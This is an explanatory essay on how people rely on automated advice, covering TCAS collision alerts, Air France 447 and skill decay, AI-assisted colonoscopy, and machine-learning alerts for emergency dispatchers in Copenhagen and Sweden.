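A similar conflict between a controller and TCAS nearly caused a collision in Japan on 31 January 2001, seventeen months before Überlingen. The controller confused two Japan Airlines flights and told the wrong one, a Boeing 747, to descend. TCAS instructed the 747 to climb, but its captain followed the controller. The other aircraft, a DC-10, was also descending, as its own TCAS had instructed. The crews avoided a collision by sight at the last moment, in daylight, but the violent manoeuvre injured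 about 100 people on the 747.

ICAO changed its rules after Überlingen, and pilots must now follow a TCAS instruction even if it conflicts with the controller's. *Resolution advisories* (2025), from the Swiss civil aviation office (BAZL), states that they must do so immediately. Pilots must also tell the controller as soon as they can, and return to their assigned altitude when TCAS announces that the conflict is over. Once a pilot reports a TCAS manoeuvre, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path.

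The main exception is when obeying would put the aircraft in greater danger. OPSGROUP, an association of flight operations staff, cites hitting the ground and stalling, in which the wings lose lift. By design, TCAS stops issuing climb and descend instructions below roughly 1,000 feet, so it can't resolve a conflict on a runway, as *AIRHILT* (2025) points out. It also can't detect aircraft without transponders, which, according to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), may include gliders and ultralights.

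### Why the machine and not the controller

A rule that crews must always obey the controller would also have prevented the Überlingen collision, so the accident alone doesn't prove that TCAS should take precedence. The better argument is that TCAS is well suited to avoiding an imminent collision and a controller isn't.

TCAS only has to determine which aircraft should climb and which should descend. It doesn't have to manage traffic or account for why the aircraft are so close, and it has better data for its task than the controller does. The radar picture in Zurich updated every 12 seconds, so it didn't show the Boeing's descent until eight seconds before the collision. The controller also needed almost eight seconds to deliver his first instruction, which went to only one crew. TCAS gave both crews coordinated instructions at the same moment.

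TCAS also gives instructions only after the normal methods of keeping aircraft apart have failed. If crews had to obey the controller over TCAS, they would be following someone who had probably missed the problem or noticed it late. In 2002, the controller also wouldn't have known what TCAS had instructed unless a pilot told him, because the system did not send its instructions to the ground.

Obeying a false alarm also usually does little harm. The aircraft typically changes altitude by a few hundred feet and perhaps abandons a landing, whereas ignoring a true alarm may kill everybody on both aircraft. By the break-even rule, a pilot should obey even if most instructions are unnecessary.

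In rare cases, the rule will require a crew to follow TCAS when the crew knows better. The BFU accepted that pilots should in principle have the final decision, but argued that in practice they have no better basis for it than TCAS provides. This is hard to dispute when two aircraft are half a minute from colliding at night. But the rule works only if crews know it and have practised it enough to act at once, and many still don't respond as they should.

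### How often pilots comply

The best recent figures come from Michalski and Drozdowski's *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (2022), a study for EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation. They used a year of radar data, covering more than nine million flight hours in Europe's busiest airspace, to examine 1,176 initial instructions that lasted at least eight seconds.

*TCAS Needs Your Help!*, by the international controllers' federation IFATCA, summarises the results: pilots followed only 38% of instructions correctly and manoeuvred in the opposite direction in 34% of cases. The second figure is misleading. Many of the instructions were to level off, and an aircraft climbing at 2,000 feet per minute may well still be climbing eight seconds later, even if its pilot is responding. The strict method counted this as "opposite". For instructions to stop climbing, the "opposite"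 share fell from 42% after eight seconds to 14% after 16.

Michalski and Drozdowski therefore added a second method, which allows for reaction time and the limits of normal acceleration. After eight seconds, it classed the responses as follows:

| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Followed | 55% |
| Too weak | 31% |
| None | 9% |
| Opposite | 1% |
| Stronger than required | 4% |

So crews seldom move opposite to the instruction, as the Tupolev crew did, but they often respond late or too gently. They do worse when the instruction is to climb or descend. By the more lenient method, they fully followed 85 of 270 such instructions (31%) and moved the opposite way in nine cases. In 38 of the 270 cases the aircraft had been flying level, as both aircraft at Überlingen had, and only two of those crews had fully followed the instruction after eight seconds. The radar updates every four seconds and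 only estimates vertical speed, so some cases may be misclassified.

Compliance seems to improve safety, though the evidence comes from few cases. Among close encounters with a climb or descend instruction, aircraft passed an average of about 460 feet apart vertically in the seven cases where the crew followed it, 280 feet in the 26 where the crew did not respond, and 100 feet in the two where the crew went the opposite way.

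The radar study did not examine why pilots fail to comply. In a survey of 3,800 pilots, summarised in *TCAS RA not followed*, the most common reason (45%) was having seen the other aircraft. The Tupolev crew had seen the Boeing too, so a sighting can feel like excellent evidence without being enough to prevent a collision. False alarms may be another reason. *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* argues that when many alerts are false, pilots respond in ways that make sense individually but make the system as a whole less safe.

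Practice appears to help pilots follow TCAS instructions. Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, found that pilots complied fully in 68% of test runs. A training programme was effective, but changes to the traffic display made no significant difference. The summary of the pilot survey recommends regular simulator sessions with unannounced TCAS instructions, which are closer to what the Tupolev crew faced than a classroom course is.

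Airbus also offers a function that lets the autopilot fly the TCAS instruction while the crew monitors it. This could prevent many late and weak responses, but automation may suit some kinds of instruction better than others. When Pritchett and Fleming tested an automatic response, full compliance rose overall, but compliance fell sharply for instructions to climb through the other aircraft's altitude.

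## Air France 447: flying skill after the automation stops

The pilots of Air France flight 447 had to take over from automation that had stopped working, whereas both crews at Überlingen had correct instructions from a machine. On 1 June 2009 their Airbus A330 was cruising at night from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft hit the Atlantic 4 minutes and 23 seconds later, and all 228 people on board died. The French air accident investigators' *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (BEA, 2012) reconstructs the flight from its recorders, which search teams recovered from the seabed almost two years after the crash. All the automation involved was the older, rule-based kind.

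### From blocked sensors to a stall

The captain had left for a rest break about eight minutes earlier, and two copilots were at the controls. An airliner measures its airspeed with pitot probes, small tubes that face the oncoming air, and ice crystals had probably blocked them. The speed readings no longer agreed, so the autopilot and automatic engine control disconnected. The flight computers also switched to a backup mode, without the protection that normally prevents a pilot from stalling the aircraft.

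The fault was manageable. The speed readings were wrong for about a minute at most, and the pilots were supposed to set a suitable nose angle and engine power while they worked out the problem. Even in the backup mode, the aircraft would more or less hold its height for a while without help, so the pilot mainly had to keep the wings level.

The copilot who was flying moved his sidestick almost fully from side to side to stop the aircraft rolling. He also pulled it back, which raised the nose to 11 degrees within about ten seconds. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute and lost speed. BEA attributes the first pull to surprise but can only suggest reasons why he kept the nose up, such as stress or his earlier wish to climb out of the clouds. The other copilot noticed the climb and asked him several times to descend. He lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb.

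A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. The stall warning began to sound continuously 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. The copilot applied full power and kept pulling back. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet, 3,000 feet above its cruising altitude, and then began to fall. When the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the disconnection, the aircraft was dropping at 10,000 feet per minute with its nose still raised. None of the three pilots recognised the stall.

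### The stall warning and the flight director

The stall warning stopped after 54 seconds, although the stall was getting worse. When the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the readings of the wing's angle to the air as invalid, which silenced the warning. When the copilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning restarted, and it stopped when he raised the nose. BEA believes that at least twice he reacted to the restarted warning by pulling back.

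This probably didn't cause the accident, because by then it was doubtful that anyone could have recovered the aircraft. It matters more that the crew didn't respond to the first 54 seconds of the stall warning, which was accurate. Brief warnings just after the disconnection may have made it seem unreliable, and an altitude alarm had been sounding for most of the time since. The copilot may also have thought he was flying too fast, because the aircraft was shaking and pilots learned to associate shaking with excessive speed as well as with a stall. He later cut the engines to idle, which fits this explanation. His reaction wasn't unusual, since in earlier incidents where pilots lost their speed readings, almost all the crews who heard the stall warning considered it irrelevant.

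The flight director may have misled him too. It displays green crossbars that show the pilot how to move the nose. The bars disappeared when the speed readings failed, then reappeared several times without any action by the crew. Four seconds before the continuous stall warning began, they came back in a different mode, which commanded a climb of 1,400 feet per minute. BEA thinks the copilot probably tried to follow them, but the recorders did not store the position of the bars and he never mentioned them. If BEA is right, he was following the flight director when he should have been responding to the stall warning.

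In the emergency procedure for unreliable airspeed, pilots switch off the flight director. Neither copilot called for the procedure, although both had said that something was wrong with the speeds. The computers had detected that the readings disagreed, but no message on the pilots' screens made this clear. BEA also questioned whether the flight director's bars should reappear by themselves, since the autopilot stays off until a pilot switches it back on.

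### What the copilots had practised

Both copilots had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed in the six months before the accident, but they knew the scenario in advance and the exercise produced no fault messages. On the night of the accident they faced a rapid series of messages and did not connect what they saw with the procedure they had rehearsed. They had never practised the procedure at high altitude.

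They had also never trained to fly by hand at high altitude, where the margin between normal flight and a stall is much smaller. They had practised stalls only in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions when they qualified on a different Airbus, in 1998 and 2004. Those sessions simulated flight at about 10,000 feet, and the pilots knew that the stall warning was coming. The airline's manual had 38 pages on the physics of high-altitude flight, but BEA took the copilot's climb as a sign that he had not absorbed them.

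These gaps can't fully explain the accident. Other crews who lost their speed readings in cruise had also failed to apply the emergency procedure, yet none had strayed far from their flight path. BEA concluded that the mild outcomes of those flights were part of the problem, because the airline, the manufacturer and the regulators had assumed that the procedure was protecting crews when nobody was using it.

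### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described the general problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), 26 years before the crash. She was writing mainly about industrial plants where an operator watches an automatic system and takes over when something goes wrong. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who keeps the hardest tasks but loses the easier ones that used to provide practice.

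Manual control is the first skill to suffer when operators only monitor a machine. An experienced operator makes a few well-judged adjustments, while an inexperienced one overcorrects and makes the process swing around its target. Bainbridge argued that a skilled operator who spends years watching a machine may become an inexperienced one again. They also can't easily tell whether the fault or their own corrections are causing the strange behaviour. The way Air France 447 rolled just after the autopilot disconnected looks much like this kind of overcorrection, although BEA attributes it to surprise and an unfamiliar control mode rather than to lost skill.

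Knowledge also fades, because people remember best what they use often. Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace practice, since people need to act on what they learn and see the result. Operators who have only been watching also lack a detailed sense of what the process is doing. She noted that operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. The captain of flight 447 had less than three minutes to understand the situation, and his two colleagues could not explain what had happened.

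Operators usually have to take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than usual. But automation reduces their skill, because a more reliable system gives them fewer chances to practise. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

This was an argument built on earlier research, not an experiment, and it doesn't imply that automation makes a system more dangerous overall. An autopilot that rarely disconnects may prevent far more accidents than it contributes to. Her more worrying point was that the first people to supervise automated plants had learned by running them manually, and their successors would not have that experience. A review three decades later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, concludes that technology has become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remain.

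### Which flying skills fade

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested what airline pilots could still do without their automation. They put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, into a simulator and switched off different systems.

The pilots' hand-eye skills (reading the instruments and moving the controls) remained fairly good. During the arrival phase, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude in 2% of cases with the autopilot on and 10% when flying by hand. The difference was not statistically significant, though a real difference could easily go undetected in a sample of 16. Only two of the pilots said they practised, even sometimes, with both the autopilot and the flight director off.

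Keeping track of the flight went much worse. The researchers took away the computer that normally manages the route and asked the pilots to navigate with older radio equipment. Nearly all of them could still operate it, but many lost track of where they were or what came next:

| Error | Pilots out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 |
| Did not fly the published heading after abandoning it | 6 |
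| Did not set the correct final approach course | 4 |
| Descended below the minimum altitude | 3 |

Only one pilot made no errors on the navigation tasks. "You have to build that picture, rely on it, and update it," Casner told Inside Science.

Casner and colleagues also blocked the simulator's airspeed sensors, as ice had probably done on flight 447, and disabled the automatic fault warnings. All 16 pilots said something was wrong and 15 diagnosed the problem, but 15 also followed the false readings until the stall warning went off. Fourteen then lowered the nose, as the Air France copilot should have done, but only five added power. Half of the pilots set off the warning no more than twice, and the rest set it off between four and 13 times. The pilots seem to have found it easier to recognise the failure than to deal with it, even though they were in a simulator and had good reason to expect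 trouble.

These results only partly support Bainbridge's expectation that manual control would deteriorate without use. They fit better with a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch and colleagues, which Casner's team describes. After four months without flying, pilots kept most of their hand-eye skill but had lost much of their ability to recall procedures and keep track of the flight. Still, a pilot who can hold a heading by hand on a routine approach may not be able to handle an aircraft near a stall at 38,000 feet.

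Pilots may keep their mental skills better if they follow closely what the automation is doing. In Casner's study, pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, and mind-wandering accounted for about 30% of the differences in their error rates. But the study didn't show that inattention had weakened their skills over the years, because pilots whose minds tend to wander may simply perform worse when tested.

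### Rules and guidance on manual flying

BEA recommended that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) require regular exercises in flying by hand close to a stall and recovering from one, including at high altitude. European rules now include training in preventing and recovering from a loss of control. Since March 2019, US airlines have had to train pilots to fly by hand without reliable airspeed and to recover from a full stall, which are almost exactly the skills the Air France copilots lacked.

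Guidance on everyday flying is looser. In a 2013 safety alert, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to give pilots opportunities to fly by hand when the workload is low. It suggested they do so outside the high-altitude airspace where aircraft fly with reduced vertical spacing, so practice at cruising altitude largely has to happen in a simulator. A 2022 FAA advisory circular on managing an aircraft's flight path covers manual flying, monitoring and the use of automation, but advisory circulars generally recommend practices rather than require them.

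More hand flying won't necessarily preserve the skills pilots need when the automation stops. Casner and colleagues doubt that following the flight director's commands maintains a pilot's skill at reading instruments, because the system still calculates what the pilot should do. Their results also suggest that pilots need practice at navigation and diagnosis more than at moving the controls.

### Colonoscopy with and without AI

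Doctors may face a similar problem with AI that has learned from data. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen as the doctor works. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how well doctors performed without this software after they had become used to it.

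Four Polish clinics introduced the AI in late 2021 as part of a trial, and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

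The drop is too large to dismiss as chance, but the study can't prove that AI caused it. It had no comparison group of clinics that never adopted AI, and the patients before and after were different people. Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The clinics filled the gap with patients from their waiting lists and did almost twice as many of the examinations the researchers were counting. Busier doctors may have missed more adenomas, or the new patients may have had fewer. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex and still found a decline, but they didn't know why more than a third of the patients had come in.

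The decline is harder to interpret because doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients even with the AI on, compared with 28.4% before they had any AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because the unassisted doctors had already become worse. But a change in the patients could also have lowered detection rates both with and without the AI. Doctors continued to find about the same number of advanced adenomas, which matter more for cancer, per examination.

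Even if AI caused the decline, the doctors may have searched less carefully because they were used to having help, without having lost any ability. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades. In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors with AI may shift their attention to other parts of the examination, and that this becomes dangerous only if hospitals don't preserve the skills needed when the AI is absent or wrong. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors called their work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for rigorous trials.

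Later evidence is mixed. An October 2025 editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, describes a Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues of more than 4,700 colonoscopies over three years. Doctors got no worse at working without AI, and those who had been good at finding adenomas improved. However, the study took place at a single centre, and its team included developers of the software. A February 2026 letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, points out that doctors in the same study found invasive cancer more than twice as often without AI as with it. The letter suggests that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths, which would be a problem with how people work with AI rather than a loss of skill without it. The study didn't assign patients to AI at random, though, so the software may not explain the difference.

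*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, calls the research on deskilling inconsistent and cites a prospective trial that found no change in skill. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, is more confident that deskilling has begun in medicine and other fields. She reports a survey in which 77% of US physicians worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. For colonoscopy, at least, their worry is reasonable but unproven.

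### Lost skills and skills never learned

Skill decay means losing an ability one used to have. It's easy to confuse with never having learned the skill, because both lead to the same failure in an emergency, but NASA slides on airline accidents list the two problems separately. The Air France copilots had never trained to fly by hand at high altitude, so they can't have lost that ability. They had learned to lower the nose in a stall at the start of their careers, so decay better explains their failure to do it, though stress and confusion could also account for it. Casner's pilots all reported thorough early training in the older method of navigation, and none had kept it up, so decay is likely. To be sure, researchers would have to test the same people before and after a period without practice.

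Refresher sessions can restore a faded skill, but someone who never had it needs to learn it properly first. In another letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov warn that trainees who always work with AI may never learn to search the way the best doctors do.

Some lost skills don't need replacing. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon who once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Years later, he says, surgeons could handle many of those complications without open surgery. Pilots, however, need to be able to fly manually as long as autopilots can disconnect in flight.

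Where people do need the skill, regular practice is the best-supported way to keep it, especially for mental skills, which can fade within months. Practice needn't always be expensive. Casner and colleagues cite good evidence that computer-based simulators might be enough to maintain mental skills. Bainbridge thought a primitive simulator could teach a system's basic behaviour, though people need a realistic one to learn fast reactions.

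Repeating the same exercise seems to help much less. In Casner's study, pilots who had sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's refresher courses did no better than the others when the instruments failed. The researchers suspect that airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures. The BEA recommended adding surprise to simulator training for a similar reason. The evidence for doing so comes more from the poor results of predictable exercises than from direct tests of surprise training.

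Training people to question a machine's advice, as in the experiments on automation bias, doesn't teach them to do the job when the advice stops. Both letters propose scheduled practice for doctors with the AI switched off, and van de Sande and colleagues also want hospitals to track performance with and without AI separately. These ideas are sensible, but neither letter cites a trial showing that such practice preserves skill. If the AI does help doctors find adenomas, patients examined on the practice days will also get a slightly worse examination. Practising in a simulator would avoid this.

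## Cardiac arrest alerts for emergency dispatchers in Copenhagen

Researchers in Copenhagen gave emergency dispatchers software that detected more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did, yet the dispatchers recognised hardly any more arrests with it than without it. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports the randomised trial. Unlike TCAS and the other cockpit systems, this software was trained on data, in this case recordings of real emergency calls.

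In a cardiac arrest the heart stops pumping blood. A dispatcher who recognises one can talk the caller through cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), pressing on the patient's chest to keep blood moving until the ambulance arrives. The chance of survival falls by about 10% for every minute without CPR, according to *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, 2021), an ethical and technical assessment of the Copenhagen software. Two of the trial's authors helped write the assessment.

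A patient in cardiac arrest can't speak, so the dispatcher depends on the caller's description. Juul Grabmayr, Dicker and colleagues (2024), in *Optimising telecommunicator recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, reviewed 62 studies of what makes arrests hard to recognise. The most common obstacle was agonal breathing, a reflex gasping that occurs in 30% to 60% of arrests and that callers often describe as normal breathing. They cite an earlier review in which dispatchers recognised 79% of arrests overall, though the figure ranged from 46% to 98% across studies. Dispatchers also get little practice. In Copenhagen, each handles only 10 to 20 arrests a year.

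### From a phone call to an alert

The software used a speech-recognition model to turn the call into text as people spoke. A second model estimated the probability of cardiac arrest from the words so far and updated it every second. If the probability passed a fixed threshold, an alert appeared on the dispatcher's main screen. For example, the probability rose if the caller said the patient was unconscious and rose again if they mentioned blue lips, and the two together could trigger an alert.

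An earlier version also used background sounds, but passing buses and chairs scraping on the floor caused too many false alerts. The developers restricted it to words, although this excluded the sound of agonal breathing, a strong sign of an arrest. They still accepted a fair number of false alerts because they considered a missed arrest much worse. The alert came without reasons. The software never indicated that a call was *not* an arrest, which was sensible because it did worse when the caller wasn't with the patient, had a strong dialect or didn't speak Danish.

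*Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest* (Blomberg, Folke and colleagues, 2019) tested the software on recordings of 108,607 emergency calls from 2014 and compared its results with what dispatchers had done on those calls. The software detected 84.1% of cardiac arrests, while the dispatchers detected 72.5%. It took a median of 44 seconds, compared with 54 for the dispatchers.

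### The trial

The software ran on live calls for 16 months from September 2018. Each time it detected a possible arrest, a random draw determined whether the dispatcher saw the alert. The researchers later checked a national registry to confirm which patients had had a cardiac arrest, and analysed 654 of the confirmed cases.

| | Alert shown (318 arrests) | Alert hidden (336 arrests) |
|---|---|---|
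| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.72 minutes | 1.70 minutes |
| Dispatcher began CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |
| Average time to CPR instructions | 2.52 minutes | 2.48 minutes |

None of these differences was statistically significant. For the main result, the recognition rate, Blomberg and colleagues report P = .15, meaning chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 15% of the time.

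The paper has some small inconsistencies, none of which changes the conclusion. The text gives the recognition rate with alerts as 93.1%, which matches 296 out of 318, but a table gives 93.7%. A passage on recognition times swaps the two groups' counts, 304 and 296. A standard test on the counts in the text gives a P-value of about .23, not the reported .15. The researchers also registered the trial late, which would be more worrying if the result had been positive. They date the registration to August 2019, but the public entry, *Machine Learning Assisted Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest During Emergency Calls*, first appeared on 27 December, four days before enrolment ended.

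### Why four out of five alerts were false

The researchers also compared the software with the dispatchers on all 169,049 calls that it processed, including those without an alert.

| | Software | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of arrests detected) | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Specificity (share of other calls correctly left unflagged) | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| Positive predictive value (share of alarms that were real) | 17.8% | 55.8% |

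A specificity of 97.4% sounds excellent, but only 1,110 of the calls, or one in 152, were about a cardiac arrest. The software detected 85.0% of these, which is about 944. It also flagged 2.6% of the other 167,939 calls, which is about 4,366. The share of its alerts that were real was therefore

944 / (944 + 4,366) = 17.8%.

By the same calculation, the dispatchers detected about 860 arrests and raised about 670 false alarms. So the software detected roughly 84 more arrests than they did, but raised about 3,700 more false alarms. For half of its alerts to be correct at the same sensitivity, it would have needed a specificity of 99.4%.

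### Is it worth obeying every alert?

Blomberg and colleagues worked out what would have happened if the dispatchers had seen and acted on every alert in the trial. The dispatchers would have recognised 54 more arrests: the 22 they missed with the alert on screen and the 32 they missed when it was hidden. There were also 4,283 false alerts. In nearly two-thirds of those calls, the patient had received the full emergency response anyway. Acting on the other 1,519 would have meant more ambulances driving with lights and sirens, about 28 for each extra arrest recognised.

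The break-even rule applies to the calls in which obeying an alert would have changed the dispatcher's response. There were 1,573 of these, of which 54 (3.4%) were missed arrests and 1,519 were false alerts. Obeying is therefore worthwhile only if recognising an arrest does at least 28 times as much good as sending a needless ambulance does harm. Basing the calculation on the 17.8% of all alerts that were true would lower that threshold to 4.6, but in most of those calls the dispatcher recognised the arrest anyway, and obeying would only have brought that forward by about 20 seconds on average.

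That ratio isn't unreasonable when one of the two outcomes is a death. Few people survive a cardiac arrest outside hospital even with treatment. In Sweden in 2022, 12% did, according to *Race against time* (Byrsell, 2024). If recognition over the phone raised a patient's chance of survival by five percentage points, the 54 extra arrests recognised would mean 2.7 more survivors, or one for about every 560 extra ambulances. The five-point gain is only an illustration, because the trial didn't measure survival. Under that assumption, following the alerts would be worthwhile as long as each needless ambulance had less than a 1 in 560 chance of causing another patient's death.

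On an ordinary day it probably would be. The extra work is about three ambulances a day, on top of the roughly 116 that Copenhagen was already sending with lights and sirens. On a night when every ambulance is out, the risk to other patients could be much higher. A suspected arrest also takes up a vehicle with a doctor on board, which is presumably harder to spare. The benefit may also be smaller than it looks, because dispatchers gave CPR instructions in only about 70% of the arrests they recognised. But the estimate leaves out the value of those 20 seconds in the other arrests.

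Zicari and colleagues argue that letting dispatchers ignore alerts will probably cause more deaths than requiring them to obey, since the software detects more arrests. This is probably true for patients in cardiac arrest, but the total number of deaths also depends on who else is waiting for an ambulance. The case for requiring obedience is weaker than it was for TCAS, because a dispatcher can check an alert. Dispatchers were supposed to respond to one by asking again whether the patient was conscious and breathing, which takes seconds and should expose many false alerts. But asking again won't always catch a missed arrest, because a caller who mistook gasping for breathing may well do so again.

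### Why the alerts made so little difference

Blomberg and colleagues concluded that the dispatchers had not complied with the alerts, and regretted not training them more. Preparation had consisted of four staff meetings, each with an hour of training, and a pilot month in which every alert appeared on screen.

False alerts may have taught the dispatchers to distrust the software. About 65 dispatchers received 2,581 visible alerts between them over 16 months, or two or three each per month. That is too few to wear anyone down through sheer volume, as hospital alerts can, but it may have been enough for the dispatchers to learn that most alerts were wrong. This explanation is plausible but untested, because neither Blomberg and colleagues nor Zicari and colleagues measured how much the dispatchers trusted the software.

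The trial's design is at least as good an explanation. Only calls that triggered an alert could enter it, and these were mostly the easier ones. Dispatchers recognised 77.5% of all arrests, but 90.5% of those in the trial, even when the alert was hidden. According to Zicari and colleagues, the software and the dispatchers tended to miss the same patients, so the software often couldn't alert dispatchers to the arrests they missed.

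This left room for an improvement of at most 9.5 percentage points. The researchers had chosen the size of the trial to detect a gain of ten points, based on the gap between the software and the dispatchers in the 2019 test. Dispatchers could not have achieved that gain even by following every alert. The trial also included fewer arrests than the 712 planned.

The observed gain was 2.6 percentage points, and a standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 6.8. The alerts may have helped a little. The trial found no significant improvement, but this is weaker evidence against the alerts than it sounds. Even if they had helped dispatchers catch half of the arrests they would otherwise have missed, a trial of this size would have had only about a two-in-three chance of a statistically significant result.

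The dispatchers were no faster with the alerts, even though they had room to be. On average, they recognised an arrest 20 seconds after the alert appeared. When the alert was hidden, they did so 22 seconds after it would have appeared. Acting on the alerts at once would have saved nearly all of that time, so the dispatchers evidently weren't relying on them much.

Dispatchers may have had a better reason than distrust for not acting on an alert. The software analysed both sides of the conversation, including the dispatcher's questions. A dispatcher who suspects an arrest asks about consciousness and breathing, and the answers raise the software's estimate of the probability of an arrest. The alert then appears just as the dispatcher is about to find out anyway, so there seems little point in acting on it before the caller has finished answering. Zicari and colleagues note that such questions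 could also trigger a false alert, because they make the call sound more like a cardiac arrest. This is probably the best explanation for the timing, although nobody has tested it directly. It doesn't excuse the 22 arrests that dispatchers missed with a correct alert on the screen, which look like underreliance unless the dispatchers didn't notice the alert.

The lack of explanations may have made this worse, because a dispatcher couldn't tell whether an alert reflected a detail they had overlooked or the answer they had just heard. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* uses the Copenhagen software as its example of a tool that doesn't explain its predictions.

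The same dispatchers also took both calls with visible alerts and calls without them. If the alerts taught them to listen for signs of an arrest, they would have improved on both groups of calls, and the difference between the groups would have shrunk.

After randomising the calls, the researchers excluded 4,588 of the 5,242, mostly because the alert was false. This is unlikely to have hidden a benefit, because a dispatcher can't recognise an arrest that isn't happening, and the registry determined which alerts counted as false. But it means the trial provides very little evidence about harm. The 1,519 extra ambulances are an estimate of how many more dispatchers would have sent if they had followed every alert. The researchers had randomised the false alerts too, so they could have checked whether dispatchers sent more ambulances when they saw one, but they don't report that comparison.

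Copenhagen put the software into regular use in autumn 2020, a few months before the trial results came out. The company behind it has since supplied prompts for medical 911 calls in Seattle. When Juul Grabmayr and colleagues searched the literature in June 2024, the Copenhagen trial was still the only randomised trial of any method for helping dispatchers recognise cardiac arrest. *Artificial intelligence in cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, a 2026 review, found three studies of any design on using AI to recognise an arrest or speed up the emergency response.

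### Less use in complex cases

Dispatchers may also use automation less when they seem to need it most. *Between Compliance and Complexity* (2026), a study from Ben-Gurion University in Israel, examined how ambulance dispatchers used a system that automatically chooses which vehicle to send. The more complex the event, the more often they chose the vehicle manually, although organisations buy such systems largely to help with complex events.

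This could be underreliance or good judgement. A complex event may involve facts the system has no data on, such as a blocked road or a second patient. To tell which it is, researchers would have to find out whether the dispatchers' choices or the system's worked better in the complex cases.

### A Swedish trial in which dispatchers took the advice

*Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from a trial in the Swedish regions of Uppsala and Västmanland. Dispatchers there often have two or more low-priority patients waiting when an ambulance becomes free. The trial tested software that uses the nurse's notes and the answers to triage questions to estimate which patient is at greatest risk. After the dispatcher selected the patients and pressed a button, the screen marked the one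 with the highest risk score in a random half of cases and showed nothing in the other half. Either way, the dispatcher decided after talking to the nurses who had taken the calls.

The researchers judged each decision by the vital signs that the ambulance crews later measured. With the software's advice, dispatchers sent the first ambulance to the sickest patient in 68.3% of cases, compared with 62.5% without it. Choosing at random would have achieved 55.7%. Dispatchers sent the ambulance to the software's first choice 80.9% of the time when they could see the advice and 54.0% when they couldn't. Their median decision time was 96 seconds with the advice and 202 without it, although the researchers had not planned to analyse speed.

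The improvement is less certain than the change in behaviour. It was only just significant (P = .047), and Spangler and colleagues point out that rerunning the random procedure they used to fill in missing data could make it non-significant. They also stopped at 1,245 cases instead of the planned 1,500, because the study had to go into a doctoral thesis. Dispatchers may also have repeated some comparisons in the hope of seeing the advice, which would weaken the trial but suggest that they wanted the advice.

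If the dispatchers had followed every recommendation, they would have picked the sickest patient 72.2% of the time. They overrode about 19% of the recommendations, and in those cases the software must have been right roughly 20 percentage points more often than they were. The recommendations were colour-coded by confidence. The high-confidence ones were right 78.5% of the time and the others 67.4%, but the dispatchers followed both kinds about equally often (81.7% and 80.3%).

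Several differences could explain why these dispatchers followed the advice and those in Copenhagen didn't. The Swedish dispatchers asked for it when they had to choose which patient would get the ambulance, whereas in Copenhagen it appeared in the middle of a conversation. They also did only slightly better than chance on their own, so they had much more to gain from the advice. The consequences of following it were different too. In Sweden, one of the patients had to get the ambulance, so following the advice didn't require an extra vehicle, and the software only had to be a better guide than the dispatcher's own judgement. These explanations come from comparing two trials that differed in many ways, and neither trial tested them.

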